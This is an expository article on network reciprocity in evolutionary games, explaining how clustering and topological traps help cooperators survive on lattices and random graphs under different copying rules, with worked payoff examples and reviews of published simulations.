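# Why cooperators survive on networks: clustering and topological traps as explanations of network reciprocity

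## The game, the network and the copying rule

Network reciprocity is the survival of cooperation because players interact with, and copy, only their neighbours on a network. The idea comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread or die out according to how successful they are. The theory's standard result is that when everyone interacts with everyone else, players who help others at a loss to themselves do worse than those who don't, and they gradually disappear as players imitate the more successful. On a grid or a social network, where each player interacts with only a few others, some cooperators often survive. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed this on a square grid in 1992. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, review the three decades of work that followed and remark that such simulations are easy to run but their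 results remain hard to explain.

The players in these models meet the same neighbours round after round but cannot reward or punish them for past behaviour, and they have no relatives or reputations. This rules out most of the other usual explanations of cooperation, so the survival of cooperators must result from the game, the pattern of links and the way players copy one another.

### The prisoner's dilemma in a well-mixed population

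Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Their payoffs are:

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 1 | S |
| A defector earns | T | 0 |

T is the temptation to defect, and S is what a cooperator gets for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T is above 1 and S is below 0. Defecting then gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (T instead of 1, or 0 instead of S), so two self-interested players both defect and get 0, although they could have had 1 each by cooperating. Fixing the other two payoffs at 1 and 0 loses little generality. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) point out in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* that adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes nothing under the two main copying rules below if all players have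 the same number of neighbours. If some have more neighbours than others, adding a constant does matter, because players with more neighbours receive it more often.

Now take a large population in which anyone may meet anyone, and let x be the fraction who cooperate. A cooperator earns x + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns xT. The cooperator's advantage is therefore

x(1 − T) + (1 − x)S,

and in a prisoner's dilemma both terms are negative, so it is really a disadvantage at every x. The replicator equation, the standard model of such a population, makes x change at a rate of x(1 − x) times that advantage. Cooperation shrinks until none is left. With T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, for instance, cooperators earn exactly 0.5 less than defectors whatever the mix. The average payoff in the whole population happens to equal x in this case, so a population that starts half cooperative, with an average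 of 0.5, slides towards 0 while each player who switches is copying someone better off. "Cooperation is simply not possible" is the verdict of Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, on the prisoner's dilemma under these assumptions.

Their review lists four assumptions: the population is infinite, everyone plays everyone or meets at random, nobody mutates, and strategies grow in proportion to differences in payoff. A network removes the second assumption, and a change of copying rule can remove the fourth. The two changes are easy to confuse because, in many simulations, researchers made both at once and attributed the result to the network.

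### Two neighbouring games

The experiments that distinguish between the explanations of network reciprocity also use two games milder than the prisoner's dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma has both a temptation (T above 1) and a risk (S below 0), and each of the milder games has only one of them.

In the Stag Hunt, only the risk remains. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can go off and catch a hare alone, leaving the other with nothing. Each does best by doing what the other does. In the Snowdrift game, also known as Hawk-Dove, only the temptation remains. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck, so each does best by doing the opposite of what the other does.

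On a plot with S and T as its axes, each game fills a unit square. The fourth and last square is the Harmony game, which has no dilemma.

| Game | S | T | Outcome in a well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Everyone cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | All cooperate or all defect, depending on the start |
| Snowdrift | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | A stable mixture |
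| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 | Everyone defects |

The dividing line in the Stag Hunt and the mixture in the Snowdrift come from the same formula. Setting the cooperator's advantage to zero gives

x = S / (S + T − 1).

In a Snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, the formula gives 0.5, and the balance is stable because extra cooperators make defecting more profitable. In a Stag Hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, it gives 0.65, and the balance is unstable. A population that starts with 66% cooperators rises to full cooperation, while one that starts with 64% falls to none. Along the diagonal S = −T of the Stag Hunt square, which several later experiments follow, the threshold equals T. If a network only shifts the threshold, the effect will be clear in the Stag Hunt but may not be visible in much of the prisoner's dilemma square.

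Nowak and May's game had S at 0 and T between 1 and 2, which puts it on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the Snowdrift game. Defection still wins there in a well-mixed population, but a cooperator loses nothing by meeting a defector, so this is about the mildest form of the prisoner's dilemma. Results from this game need not hold when S is negative.

### Triangles and detours

A network consists of nodes, here the players, and links between them. A node's degree is its number of neighbours. A path is a sequence of links leading from one node to another. The well-mixed population is the special case in which every node is linked to every other.

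A network of five people illustrates the remaining terms. Ada, Ben and Cleo all know each other. Cleo also knows Dan, and Dan knows Eve. The graph is a triangle with a tail, and the degrees are 2 for Ada, Ben and Dan, 3 for Cleo and 1 for Eve.

The clustering coefficient is the probability that two neighbours of a node are neighbours of each other. It equals the number of neighbour pairs that are linked divided by the total number of neighbour pairs, counted around every node. Ada has one pair (Ben and Cleo), Ben and Dan have one each, Cleo has three and Eve has none, for a total of six. Three of these pairs are linked, one for each corner of the triangle, so the coefficient is 3/6, or one half.

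A second widely used definition computes the fraction separately for each node and then averages the results, counting nodes with fewer than two neighbours as zero. For the five people that gives (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 0 + 0)/5, or about 0.47. This is close to the value from the first definition, but the two can differ widely. Newman's 2003 review *The structure and function of complex networks* lists a network of film actors with 0.20 on the first definition and 0.78 on the second, and a map of the internet with 0.035 and 0.39. The second definition gives more weight to nodes of low degree. On a regular grid every node has the same surroundings, so the two definitions agree.

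The clustering coefficient varies considerably between grids. On a square grid where each cell has four neighbours, no two of those neighbours are linked, so the coefficient is 0. On the Moore lattice, which adds the four diagonal neighbours, 12 of the 28 pairs of neighbours are linked, so it is 3/7. On the grid of degree 6, it is 2/5. A large random regular graph, in which every node has the same degree but the links are otherwise random, has almost no triangles, so it makes a good comparison for a lattice of the same degree.

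The other property that matters is whether two linked people are also connected by another path. If Ada and Ben stop speaking, news can still travel between them through Cleo, so their link has a redundant path beside it. The link between Cleo and Dan is a bridge, because without it news from Cleo could not reach Dan or Eve. The tail is a tree-like region, meaning that none of its links has a redundant path.

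Every triangle provides a detour around each of its own links, but a network can have detours without triangles. The four-neighbour grid has no triangles, yet any link can be bypassed by going around a square. A network of tight groups joined by single links can have a high clustering coefficient and still have a bottleneck between every two groups. Because clustering and the availability of detours can vary separately, simulations can test which of them explains why cooperators survive.

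### Two meanings of "cluster"

The literature uses "clustering" for two things, which has caused much confusion. The clustering coefficient is a property of the graph, and it stays constant throughout the game because the links in these models are fixed. A cooperator cluster is a group of current cooperators connected through links among themselves, and it can grow, split or vanish from one round to the next.

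Triangles in the network and clusters of cooperators can each occur without the other. If cooperators are few and scattered over a Moore lattice, there may be no cooperator cluster larger than one cell, even though the lattice still has all its triangles. Conversely, a cooperating hub and its neighbours, all of them cooperators, can form a star surrounded by defectors. If the hub has eight neighbours, it earns 8, the most a cooperator of that degree can earn, and the group need not contain any triangles. Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, found such stars surviving on random regular graphs of degree 8 at high temptation. Nowak and May's explanation that cooperators survive by forming clusters is often correct, but it does not establish that triangles in the network contributed to their survival.

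### One round of play

Most of the simulations follow the same procedure. Players start with randomly assigned strategies, usually half cooperating and half defecting. Each player plays the game once with every neighbour, using the same strategy against all of them, and adds up the payoffs. It then compares its total with that of one or more neighbours and decides what to play next. All players update their strategies at the same time, the totals reset to zero, and the next round begins. Roca, Lozano and colleagues (2010), in *Topological Traps Control Flow on Real Networks*, ran each simulation for 10,000 rounds and found that updating players one by one gave very similar results on their networks.

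Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo cooperate, that Dan and Eve defect, and that T = 1.4 and S = −0.2. Ada and Ben earn 2 each. Cleo earns 2 from Ada and Ben together and loses 0.2 to Dan, for a total of 1.8. Dan earns 1.4 from Cleo and nothing from Eve, who earns 0. What happens next depends on the copying rule.

Under unconditional imitation, each player copies its best-paid neighbour if that neighbour earned more than the player did. Cleo earned 1.8 and Dan earned 1.4, so Dan copies her and starts to cooperate. Eve copies what Dan has just played, so she keeps defecting. In the next round Cleo earns 3, Dan earns 0.8 and Eve earns 1.4. Dan's best-paid neighbour is Cleo, so he stays a cooperator. Eve's only neighbour is Dan, who earned less than she did, so she stays a defector. No player changes strategy after that, which leaves four cooperators and one defector, Eve, at the end of the tail.

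Under the more cautious replicator rule, a player looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with probability proportional to the difference. Dividing the difference by the product of the larger of the two players' degrees and the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game keeps the probability at or below 1. When Dan looks at Cleo, he copies her with probability 0.4/(3 × 1.6), or 1/12, and he looks at her only half the time, so he switches to cooperating about once in 24 rounds. Once he cooperates, he can also look at Eve, who earns 0.6 more than he does, and go back to defecting, which has a chance of 3/32 in each round. Dan therefore keeps switching indefinitely and cooperates in about 31% of rounds in the long run, while the other four never change strategy. The graph, the game and the starting point are the same as in the previous paragraph,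 where the outcome was fixed, so the change in copying rule alone explains why Dan keeps switching.

The Fermi rule adds mistakes. A player again looks at one random neighbour, and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the difference is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own and β measures how strongly payoffs count. With β = 1, Dan copies Cleo 60% of the times he looks at her, but Cleo also copies Dan 40% of the times she looks at him, although he earned less. With β = 10 the figures are 98% and 2%. As β approaches 0 both approach a coin toss, the limit known as weak selection. Physicists treat the inverse of β as noise.

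A connected population can stay mixed forever under the first two rules, as the five people did, but a finite one can't under the Fermi rule, because a run of mistakes eventually carries one strategy through the whole network. Wang and colleagues therefore treat full cooperation and full defection as the only possible end states, though at stronger selection a large population may hover around a mixed level before reaching one of them.

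The choice among these rules generally makes little difference to the outcome in a well-mixed population, but Roca and colleagues stress in their 2009 review that it becomes crucial on a network.

### Growth or blockage

When cooperators survive on a network, do they survive because triangles let them grow, or because bottlenecks stop the competition before it ends?

The case for triangles rests largely on comparisons between lattices and random graphs of equal degree. In their 2008 simulations, Roca and colleagues found that spatial arrangement had a substantial effect only where the clustering coefficient was high. The case for bottlenecks came two years later, when Roca and colleagues found populations on a real social network that never settled on one strategy. They traced this to topological traps, places where a spreading strategy stops because it has no alternative route, and concluded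 that clustering was irrelevant to the traps. Carlos Roca and Angel Sánchez worked on both papers, and the findings are compatible because the first paper is about which strategy gains ground on a graph with detours nearly everywhere, while the second is about why neither strategy takes over completely on a graph that lacks them.

The two answers also predict different outcomes. If triangles help cooperators grow in number, cooperation should spread further than on a comparable graph without triangles. A trap can shelter cooperators from defection, but it can also shelter defectors from cooperation, as the tail did for Eve. A population stuck in a mixture may therefore have more or fewer cooperators than it would without the trap.

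Both answers can be true, but of different graphs. *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions* (2020), which studies a related game that people play in pairs and in threes, found that the two conditions tend to exclude each other. Bottleneck traps were most common on networks with little clustering and very uneven degrees. It is natural to look to growth for an explanation on a Moore lattice, which has triangles and detours at every cell, and to bottlenecks on a sparse, branching network.

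## How triangles help a group of cooperators to grow

Nowak and May ran their game on a Moore lattice, with S at 0 and the temptation to defect, T, between 1 and 2. All players updated simultaneously by unconditional imitation, so the game was deterministic once the starting pattern was set. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, describe the patterns that formed from random starts. At the lowest values of T, lone defectors were scattered among cooperators. At higher values, defectors formed a web of thin lines between blocks of cooperators, and close to T = 2 the two strategies kept invading each other without either winning.

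Nowak and May also had every player play against itself, as *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) points out. Self-play gives each cooperator an extra 1 and each defector nothing, which shifts every threshold in the cooperators' favour. Most later work on this grid leaves out self-play.

Defection can fail to spread from a lone defector among cooperators. Without self-play, the defector earns 8T, more than anyone else, so all eight neighbours copy it. The nine defectors then earn less because they neighbour one another. The one in the middle earns 0, and those at the corners of the block, with only five cooperating neighbours, earn 5T. Each corner defector also touches a cooperator who earns 7, so as long as T is below 7/5, the corners go back to cooperating. Within a round or two the block shrinks to a single defector, and the cycle repeats.

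This explains why defectors may stay contained, but not how cooperators spread when they start out mixed with defectors. Nowak and May proposed that cooperators form clusters and earn enough from one another to survive.

### Local density

In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca and colleagues put this explanation into arithmetic. Take a player with k neighbours, a fraction x of whom cooperate. It earns

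k(x + (1 − x)S) as a cooperator, or kxT as a defector.

These are the payoffs of the well-mixed population multiplied by k, except that x is now a local density, which differs from player to player.

If a cooperator and a defector have the same local density, the defector earns more in any prisoner's dilemma. Write x₁ for the cooperator's local density and x₂ for the defector's. The cooperator does at least as well only if

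x₁ + (1 − x₁)S ≥ x₂T.

The left side is at most x₁ because S is negative or zero, and the right side is at least x₂ because T is above 1. So the cooperator must have more cooperating neighbours than the defector. With T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and eight neighbours each, the cooperator needs at least three more.

If half the players in a random starting pattern cooperate, about one player in 28 has, by chance, seven or eight cooperators among its eight neighbours. Cooperators with few cooperating neighbours soon disappear, while those with many tend to convert the defectors next to them. For cooperation to spread further, the converts must do well too.

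### What a convert inherits

Roca and colleagues use triangles to explain this step. Suppose a defector copies a cooperator whose other neighbours nearly all cooperate. In a network without triangles, the convert is sure of only one cooperating neighbour, the player it has just copied. Its other neighbours may all be defectors, in which case it earns little and soon switches back. In a network with triangles, some neighbours of the copied player are also neighbours of the convert. Most of them cooperate, so the convert starts with a high local density of cooperators, earns well, and becomes worth copying.

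The size of the effect depends on the clustering coefficient. If every player has k neighbours and the coefficient is C, two linked players share C(k − 1) neighbours on average. The last column below assumes that all the other neighbours of the copied player cooperate.

| Network | Clustering coefficient | Neighbours shared by a linked pair, on average | Cooperating neighbours a convert can count on |
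|---|---|---|---|
| Four-neighbour grid | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| Grid of degree 6 | 2/5 | 2 | 3 of 6 |
| Moore lattice | 3/7 | 3 | 4 of 8 |
| Random regular graph of degree 8 | about 0 | about 0 | 1 of 8 |

With S = −0.2, a typical convert earns at least 3.2 on the Moore lattice but may earn as little as −0.4 on the random graph.

However, triangles also raise the income of defectors at the edge of a cooperator cluster, because a player collects T from those same shared neighbours before it converts. Whether the cluster grows depends on which effect is larger, and finding out takes some counting.

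### A block of nine

The simplest case is a 3 by 3 block of cooperators on the Moore lattice, with defectors everywhere else and S = 0. The player in the centre has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8. A player in the middle of a side has five and earns 5, and one at a corner has three and earns 3. The best-placed defectors face the middle of a side, where they have three cooperating neighbours and earn 3T.

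Under unconditional imitation, these defectors convert if 5 > 3T, or T < 5/3. If T = 1.6, the best-placed defectors earn 4.8 and have a cooperating neighbor that earns 5, so they switch, as do the defectors on either side of them. The four defectors diagonally outside the corners do not switch until the next round. The block grows from 9 cooperators to 21 in the first round and to 37 in the second.

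At T = 1.7 the best-placed defectors earn 5.1 and have no reason to switch. Most of the cooperators earn less than 5.1, but they don't switch either, because they are all next to the centre player, who earns 8. The block therefore neither grows nor shrinks. Segovia-Martin works out the same three regimes: growth below 5/3, a standstill from 5/3 up to 8/3, and decay from 8/3 on, where the defectors' payoff of 3T overtakes the centre player's 8.

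A 2 by 3 block also grows below 5/3, because its two middle players each earn 5. But none of its players is fully surrounded by cooperators, so just above 5/3 the middle players copy the defectors and the block falls apart. A block therefore needs a fully surrounded cooperator to stand still, but not to grow.

Christoph Hauert proposed, as a rule of thumb, that cooperation on the whole grid fares as a 3 by 3 block of cooperators does. Roca and colleagues confirmed this for unconditional imitation on the Moore lattice. If the rule holds, the initial share of cooperators should hardly matter, provided that a few suitable blocks occur. Even when only a third of 10,000 players cooperate at first, the grid should contain about 27 blocks of 2 by 3 cooperators. Roca and colleagues found the boundary between full cooperation and full defection in the same place whether they started with one third,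 one half or two thirds cooperators. Some blocks fail because a stray cooperator nearby can lift a defector's income above 3T, but one block that keeps growing may be enough for cooperation to spread across the grid.

### Straight edges and slanted edges

As a block grows, its sides become long straight fronts. On the Moore lattice, a cooperator on such a front has five cooperating neighbours (two beside it and three behind) and three defecting ones. The defector opposite has three cooperating neighbours. The front moves forward if

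5 + 3S > 3T, or T − S < 5/3.

On the grid of degree 6, the cooperator at the front has four cooperating neighbours and the defector has two. The front advances if

4 + 2S > 2T, or T − S < 2.

In Roca and colleagues' simulations with unconditional imitation, these lines mark the main boundary between full cooperation and full defection. The condition T − S < 5/3 covers two ninths of the prisoner's dilemma square, and T − S < 2 covers half of it. If each player also plays against itself, as in Nowak and May's model, and S = 0, the front cooperator earns 6 instead of 5 and the limit on T rises from 5/3 to 2, the top of the range they studied.

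The same calculation gives a strange answer for the four-neighbour grid. There a cooperator on a straight front has three cooperating neighbours and the defector opposite has one, so the front advances if

3 + S > T, or T − S < 3.

Every game in the prisoner's dilemma square meets this condition. If only straight fronts mattered, cooperators would do best on the one grid without triangles. In simulations, they do much worse on that grid than on the other two.

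The calculation leaves out edges that aren't straight. On the four-neighbour grid, every player along a diagonal border, cooperator or defector, has two cooperating neighbours and two defecting ones. The cooperators earn 2 + 2S and the defectors 2T, which is more in any prisoner's dilemma, so a slanted edge never advances. On the Moore lattice, a defector at a slanted edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. But one of those three is in the second row, where it has seven cooperating neighbours and earns 7 + S. That is more than 3T throughout the prisoner's dilemma square, so the defector converts. The defector's link to the second row forms triangles with its links to the first row, and the four-neighbour grid has no such links. Slanted edges therefore advance easily on the Moore lattice, and the straight edges set the limit.

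Starting with a 3 by 3 block of cooperators on each grid, with T = 1.1 and S = −0.5, shows the difference. On the Moore lattice the block again grows from 9 to 21 to 37. On the four-neighbour grid the defector facing the middle of each side converts, which makes 13 cooperators. Each convert has only one cooperating neighbour and earns −0.5, so no defector copies it. The defectors beside it now have two cooperating neighbours and earn 2.2, while those neighbours earn at most 1. Growth therefore stops after one round, as the argument about converts implies.

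Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked through all the border positions on the four-neighbour grid. With S = 0, three comparisons matter:

- A cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns more than a defector with one if T is below 2.
- A cooperator with three earns more than a defector with two if T is below 3/2.
- A cooperator with four earns more than a defector with three if T is below 4/3.

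When T is below 4/3, cooperators end up in the majority and occupy large, nearly motionless domains. Between 4/3 and 3/2, they are a minority whose clusters grow, split and grow again without settling. From 3/2 to 2, they survive only in small clusters. All these changes happen far below the limit of 3 that the straight front suggests.

Some places on the Moore lattice also hold up the spread of cooperation. A defector in an inner corner, with cooperators along two sides, has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T, while its highest-earning cooperating neighbour earns 7. Above T = 7/5 it stays a defector, and Szabó and Fáth show that the two defectors next to it along the border do too. Straight fronts keep advancing around these corners for T up to 5/3. When two fronts close in on the same strip of defectors, they can leave a thin line of defectors in place, which produces the web of lines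 in Nowak and May's pictures.

### Triangles have to overlap

A network can have many triangles and still not help converts if the triangles sit in separate groups. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, tested this on three networks in which every player has four neighbours. The first was the ordinary four-neighbour grid, which has a clustering coefficient of 0. The second, with a coefficient of 1/2, consisted of groups of four players, all linked to one another, with a single link from each player to another group. The third, with a coefficient of 1/3, was the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles joined at their corners, so that each player belongs to two triangles.

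Szabó and colleagues used the Fermi rule, set S just below 0, and studied what happens as mistakes become very rare. On the kagome lattice cooperators survived up to T = 3/2. On the network of separate groups they died out at any T above 1, as on the grid without triangles, even though this network had the highest clustering coefficient of the three. The clustering coefficient therefore can't be the whole explanation. They conjectured that, when mistakes are rare, cooperation lasts only where overlapping triangles form a chain across the entire network. The triangular grid and the Moore lattice fitted this pattern, as did the honeycomb and simple cubic lattices, which have no triangles and where cooperators died out.

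In the separate groups, cooperation fails to spread across the single link from one group to the next. Suppose all four members of one group cooperate, and a defector in the next group copies the cooperator it is linked to. This new cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1. The other three members of its group are not linked to the player it copied. Each of them earns T from the new cooperator and has no neighbour with a higher payoff to copy, so they keep defecting. Before long, the new cooperator copies one of them and defects again.

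Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2006), in *Cooperation in noisy case*, explain why cooperators do better when triangles are joined at the corners. Three cooperators in a triangle earn 2 each from one another. One of them, Ann, also belongs to a second triangle with two defectors, Bob and Carl, who earn T each. If Bob copies Ann, he earns only 1 and may well switch back. But Carl then earns 2T from Ann and Bob, while Ann earns 3 from her three cooperating neighbours. If T is below 3/2, Carl is likely to copy Ann before Bob switches back, which makes the second triangle as stable as the first. Cooperation can then spread from triangle to triangle in the same way. Simulations on the kagome lattice gave the same limit of 3/2.

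The process stops where two branches of cooperating triangles come close to each other, because a defector between them can exploit both at once. This happens often on the kagome lattice, where the triangles form closed rings. Vukov and colleagues therefore also joined triangles at random, which made rings rare. The clustering coefficient was still 1/3, but cooperators survived at higher temptation than on the kagome lattice. When mistakes were rare, this network was the best for cooperation among the networks of degree 4 that they compared. It has no spatial layout, so cooperators don't need one to benefit from the way the triangles connect.

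The conjecture rests on simulations of a modest number of regular networks, and Szabó and colleagues noted an exception themselves. If players stand in a line and each is linked to the two nearest players on each side, the whole line is made of overlapping triangles, but the population still switches sharply from all cooperators to all defectors as T rises. Szabó and Fáth report preliminary simulations in which the highest T that lets cooperators survive on this line falls to 1 as copying mistakes vanish. Overlapping triangles seem to be necessary for cooperation to last when copying is nearly free of mistakes, but they aren't always sufficient.

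### Why the prisoner's dilemma is harder

The local-density argument explains the Stag Hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma. In this argument, a network's only effect is to raise the density of cooperators around players above the population average. In the Stag Hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, the threshold is 65%, so a well-mixed population that starts with 50% cooperators ends with none. On a Moore lattice, some neighbourhoods start above 65%, and triangles let this high density spread. When Roca and colleagues ran this game on the lattice with the replicator rule, starting from 50%, cooperators took over the whole population.

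A prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, so a general rise in density doesn't change the outcome. In a Snowdrift game it reduces cooperation, because players stop switching once the density around them reaches the balance point, and by then the average across the whole population is below that point. As this reasoning predicts, Roca and colleagues found that with the replicator rule, cooperation rose greatly in the Stag Hunt, fell somewhat in the Snowdrift game and barely changed in the prisoner's dilemma.

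Cooperators gain in the prisoner's dilemma only if they have more cooperating neighbours than the defectors they compete with, and keep that lead as the border moves. Along a straight front on the Moore lattice, each cooperator at the border has five cooperating neighbours and each defector has three. Unconditional imitation preserves this lead because all the defectors in the first row along a long front convert at the same time, so the new front is also straight.

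When players convert one at a time, the front becomes ragged. With T = 1.5 and S = 0, cooperators on a straight front earn 5 and the defectors opposite earn 4.5. If one defector converts, it stands alone in front of the line, where it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defectors on either side of it gain a fourth cooperating neighbour, so their income rises to 6. That is more than the convert earns, and more than the 5 earned by some cooperators in the line behind, who may then start to defect. Szabó and Fáth likewise attribute the lower cooperation under one-at-a-time, noisy copying to irregular fronts, which favour defectors.

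Roca and colleagues tried five copying rules, and only unconditional imitation substantially raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It also matters that nearly all players follow this rule. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* repeated Nowak and May's set-up, including self-play, but mixed in players who used other copying rules. Cooperation was much lower than in a population of only unconditional imitators.

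## Lattices and random graphs of equal degree compared

If triangles help cooperators to spread, then removing the triangles from a network without changing each player's number of neighbours should reduce cooperation. Comparing a lattice with a random regular graph of the same degree comes close to testing this, because the random graph has almost no triangles. Early studies reached opposite conclusions.

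### Fixed partners or triangles

Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod (2001), in *The Role of Social Structure in the Maintenance of Cooperative Regimes*, found that cooperators did just as well on a random graph as on a grid. They simulated 256 players with four neighbours each. Each meeting was a four-move prisoner's dilemma rather than a one-shot game, so players could react to their partner's previous move. A strategy consisted of the probabilities of cooperating on the first move, after the partner had cooperated, and after the partner had defected. Each player scored 3 per move for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. At the end of each period, players copied their best-scoring neighbour, with some errors, if it had scored more than they had.

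They ran each arrangement 30 times for 2,500 periods. The average payoffs over the last 1,000 periods were:

| Partners | Average payoff per move |
|---|---|
| New random partners in every period | 1.091 |
| Neighbours on a four-neighbour grid | 2.557 |
| Fixed random partners, four for each player | 2.575 |
| Fixed random partners, numbers varying between players | 2.480 |
| The same, with a 10% chance of a substitute for each partner | 2.385 |
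| The same, with a 30% chance | 2.100 |
| The same, with a 50% chance | 1.257 |

Cooperation collapsed when partners kept changing, but when partners were fixed, it made no practical difference whether they were neighbours on a grid or chosen at random. Cohen and colleagues call the decisive property context preservation. A player who copies a successful cooperative neighbour stays next to that neighbour, so the two go on benefiting from each other. A successful exploiter also attracts imitators, but they stay next to it too, so it soon has nobody left to exploit. The same three researchers, Axelrod, Riolo and Cohen, conclude in *Beyond Geography* that cooperation over networks doesn't need clustering as long as the links are stable.

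However, their grid had no triangles. Axelrod and colleagues point out that a player shares two neighbours with the player one step north and one step east. Those two players are not linked to each other, so the overlap produces squares, not triangles. The experiment therefore compared two networks with clustering coefficients of about 0. The players could also punish a defector within the four moves, and the strategies that prevailed resembled Tit for Tat, which cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection. The results are good evidence that fixed partners matter, but weak evidence about triangles. Cohen and colleagues did not rule out a role for clustering, and mention small positive effects in other runs.

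Ifti, Killingback and Doebeli reached the opposite conclusion in *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on the spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*. In their game, each player chooses how much to invest in its partners. An investment of I lowers the investor's payoff by 0.7 × I and raises the partner's by 8(1 − e^(−I)). In a well-mixed population, investment falls to zero. On a Moore lattice, where players copied the neighbour with the highest payoff, average investment settled at about 1.05. When Ifti and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood, the average hardly changed with 24 neighbours, but fell to about 0.85 with 48, 0.6 with 80 and close to zero with 120.

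To find out whether clustering was responsible, Ifti and colleagues turned from lattices to networks of 6,000 players. Some imitated a social network, in which people introduce two of their acquaintances to each other and so create many triangles. The others were random graphs. Cooperation broke down above an average of about 150 neighbours per player in the social network and about 20 in the random graph. The researchers took this as a very strong argument that clustering sustains cooperation. But degrees are also much more uneven in the social network, because introductions favour people who already know many others, and uneven degrees can affect cooperation too.

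Roca and colleagues proposed in 2008 that the two groups reached different conclusions because they used different lattices. Cohen and colleagues used a lattice of degree 4, where the clustering coefficient is 0, so replacing it with a random graph removed no triangles. Ifti and colleagues used degree 8, where the coefficient is 3/7. The proposal explains Cohen and colleagues' result well. It explains Ifti and colleagues' result less well, because they based their case for clustering mainly on the social networks and never compared a lattice of degree 8 with a random graph of the same degree. Roca and colleagues made that comparison themselves, and it is the better evidence for their proposal.

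### The same test across games and copying rules

Earlier work, including a broad survey by Christoph Hauert, had compared lattices with the well-mixed population. Unlike a well-mixed population, a lattice gives players a few fixed partners and arranges those partners in space, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Adding a random regular graph separates them. Any difference between the well-mixed population and the random graph must come from having few, fixed partners, and any difference between the random graph and the lattice must come from the arrangement.

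Roca and colleagues used 10,000 players and networks of degree 4, 6 and 8. They varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, giving a 41 by 41 grid of games that covers all four squares of the plot. They ran each game 100 times for every combination of network and copying rule. Half the players cooperated at the start, and each run on a random graph used a newly drawn graph. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and if the population was still mixed, they used the average over the last 1,000 as the result. Hauert had stopped after 48 rounds on a grid of 51 by 51 players, but Roca and colleagues found that populations of about this size need well over 1,000 rounds to settle, especially in Stag Hunt games, where a cooperator cluster may take a long time to fill the lattice.

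Under the replicator rule, the lattice and the random graph gave similar results at degree 4. They differed only at degrees 6 and 8, where the lattice showed a large gain in the Stag Hunt and a smaller loss in the Snowdrift game. On random graphs, the effect of the network fades as degree increases, as one would expect if players with more neighbours see a more representative sample of the population. On lattices, the effect grows from degree 4 to degrees 6 and 8, where triangles appear.

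The size of the effect depended on the copying rule. A variant in which players compare themselves with all their neighbours at once gave nearly the same results as the replicator rule. Under the Moran rule, each player chooses whom to copy from among itself and its neighbours, with probability proportional to payoff, so it sometimes copies a neighbour who did worse. With this rule, the lattices of degree 6 and 8 still helped cooperators in the Stag Hunt, but much less than under the replicator rule.

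Unconditional imitation produced the largest effects. Random graphs alone now raised cooperation in the Stag Hunt and, slightly, in the prisoner's dilemma. At degree 4 the lattice added little, and the boundaries between outcomes lay in the same places on both networks because players on each compare the same possible payoffs. A cooperator linked to a defector can have from zero to three other cooperators as neighbours, and the defector can have from one to four. Without triangles the two players share no neighbours, so every combination of these numbers is possible on either network. At degrees 6 and 8, the lattices produced nearly full cooperation in the Stag Hunt and large gains in the Snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma.

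The copying rule also explains why Hauert and Michael Doebeli found in 2004 that a lattice often reduces cooperation in the Snowdrift game. Their result was puzzling because that game is more favorable to cooperators than the one in which Nowak and May had found that a lattice greatly increased cooperation. Hauert and Doebeli set S to 2 − T, so that cooperators settle at a fraction 2 − T of a well-mixed population. They used the replicator rule, while Nowak and May had used unconditional imitation. When Roca and colleagues ran both games under both rules for their 2009 review, the lattice raised cooperation in the Snowdrift game up to a T of about 1.7 under unconditional imitation, but only up to about 1.15 under the replicator rule.

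Letting players update one at a time made almost no difference under the replicator rule. Under unconditional imitation, it mattered mainly in Snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance reported in 1993 that cooperation vanished when players updated one at a time, and the single game they studied lies in that region. Updating one at a time makes a front ragged, as chance does, but it seems to harm cooperators less.

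### A few long links

Players are also farther apart on a lattice than on a random graph. On a grid of 10,000 players, a strategy may take dozens of steps to spread between two places, while on a random graph of the same size it takes only a handful. Distance might protect cooperators, for instance by giving a cluster time to grow before defectors arrive from elsewhere.

Roca and colleagues tested this with small-world networks, which combine the many triangles of a lattice with the short distances of a random graph. They randomly swapped links in their lattices with a probability of 0.01, without changing any player's degree. This destroys hardly any triangles but drastically shortens the typical path. At degree 8, cooperation ended at almost the same level as on the untouched lattice under all four rules they tried. It reached that level sooner, presumably because the long links let clusters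 spread to new places. Higher rates of swapping gave similar results as long as the clustering coefficient stayed high.

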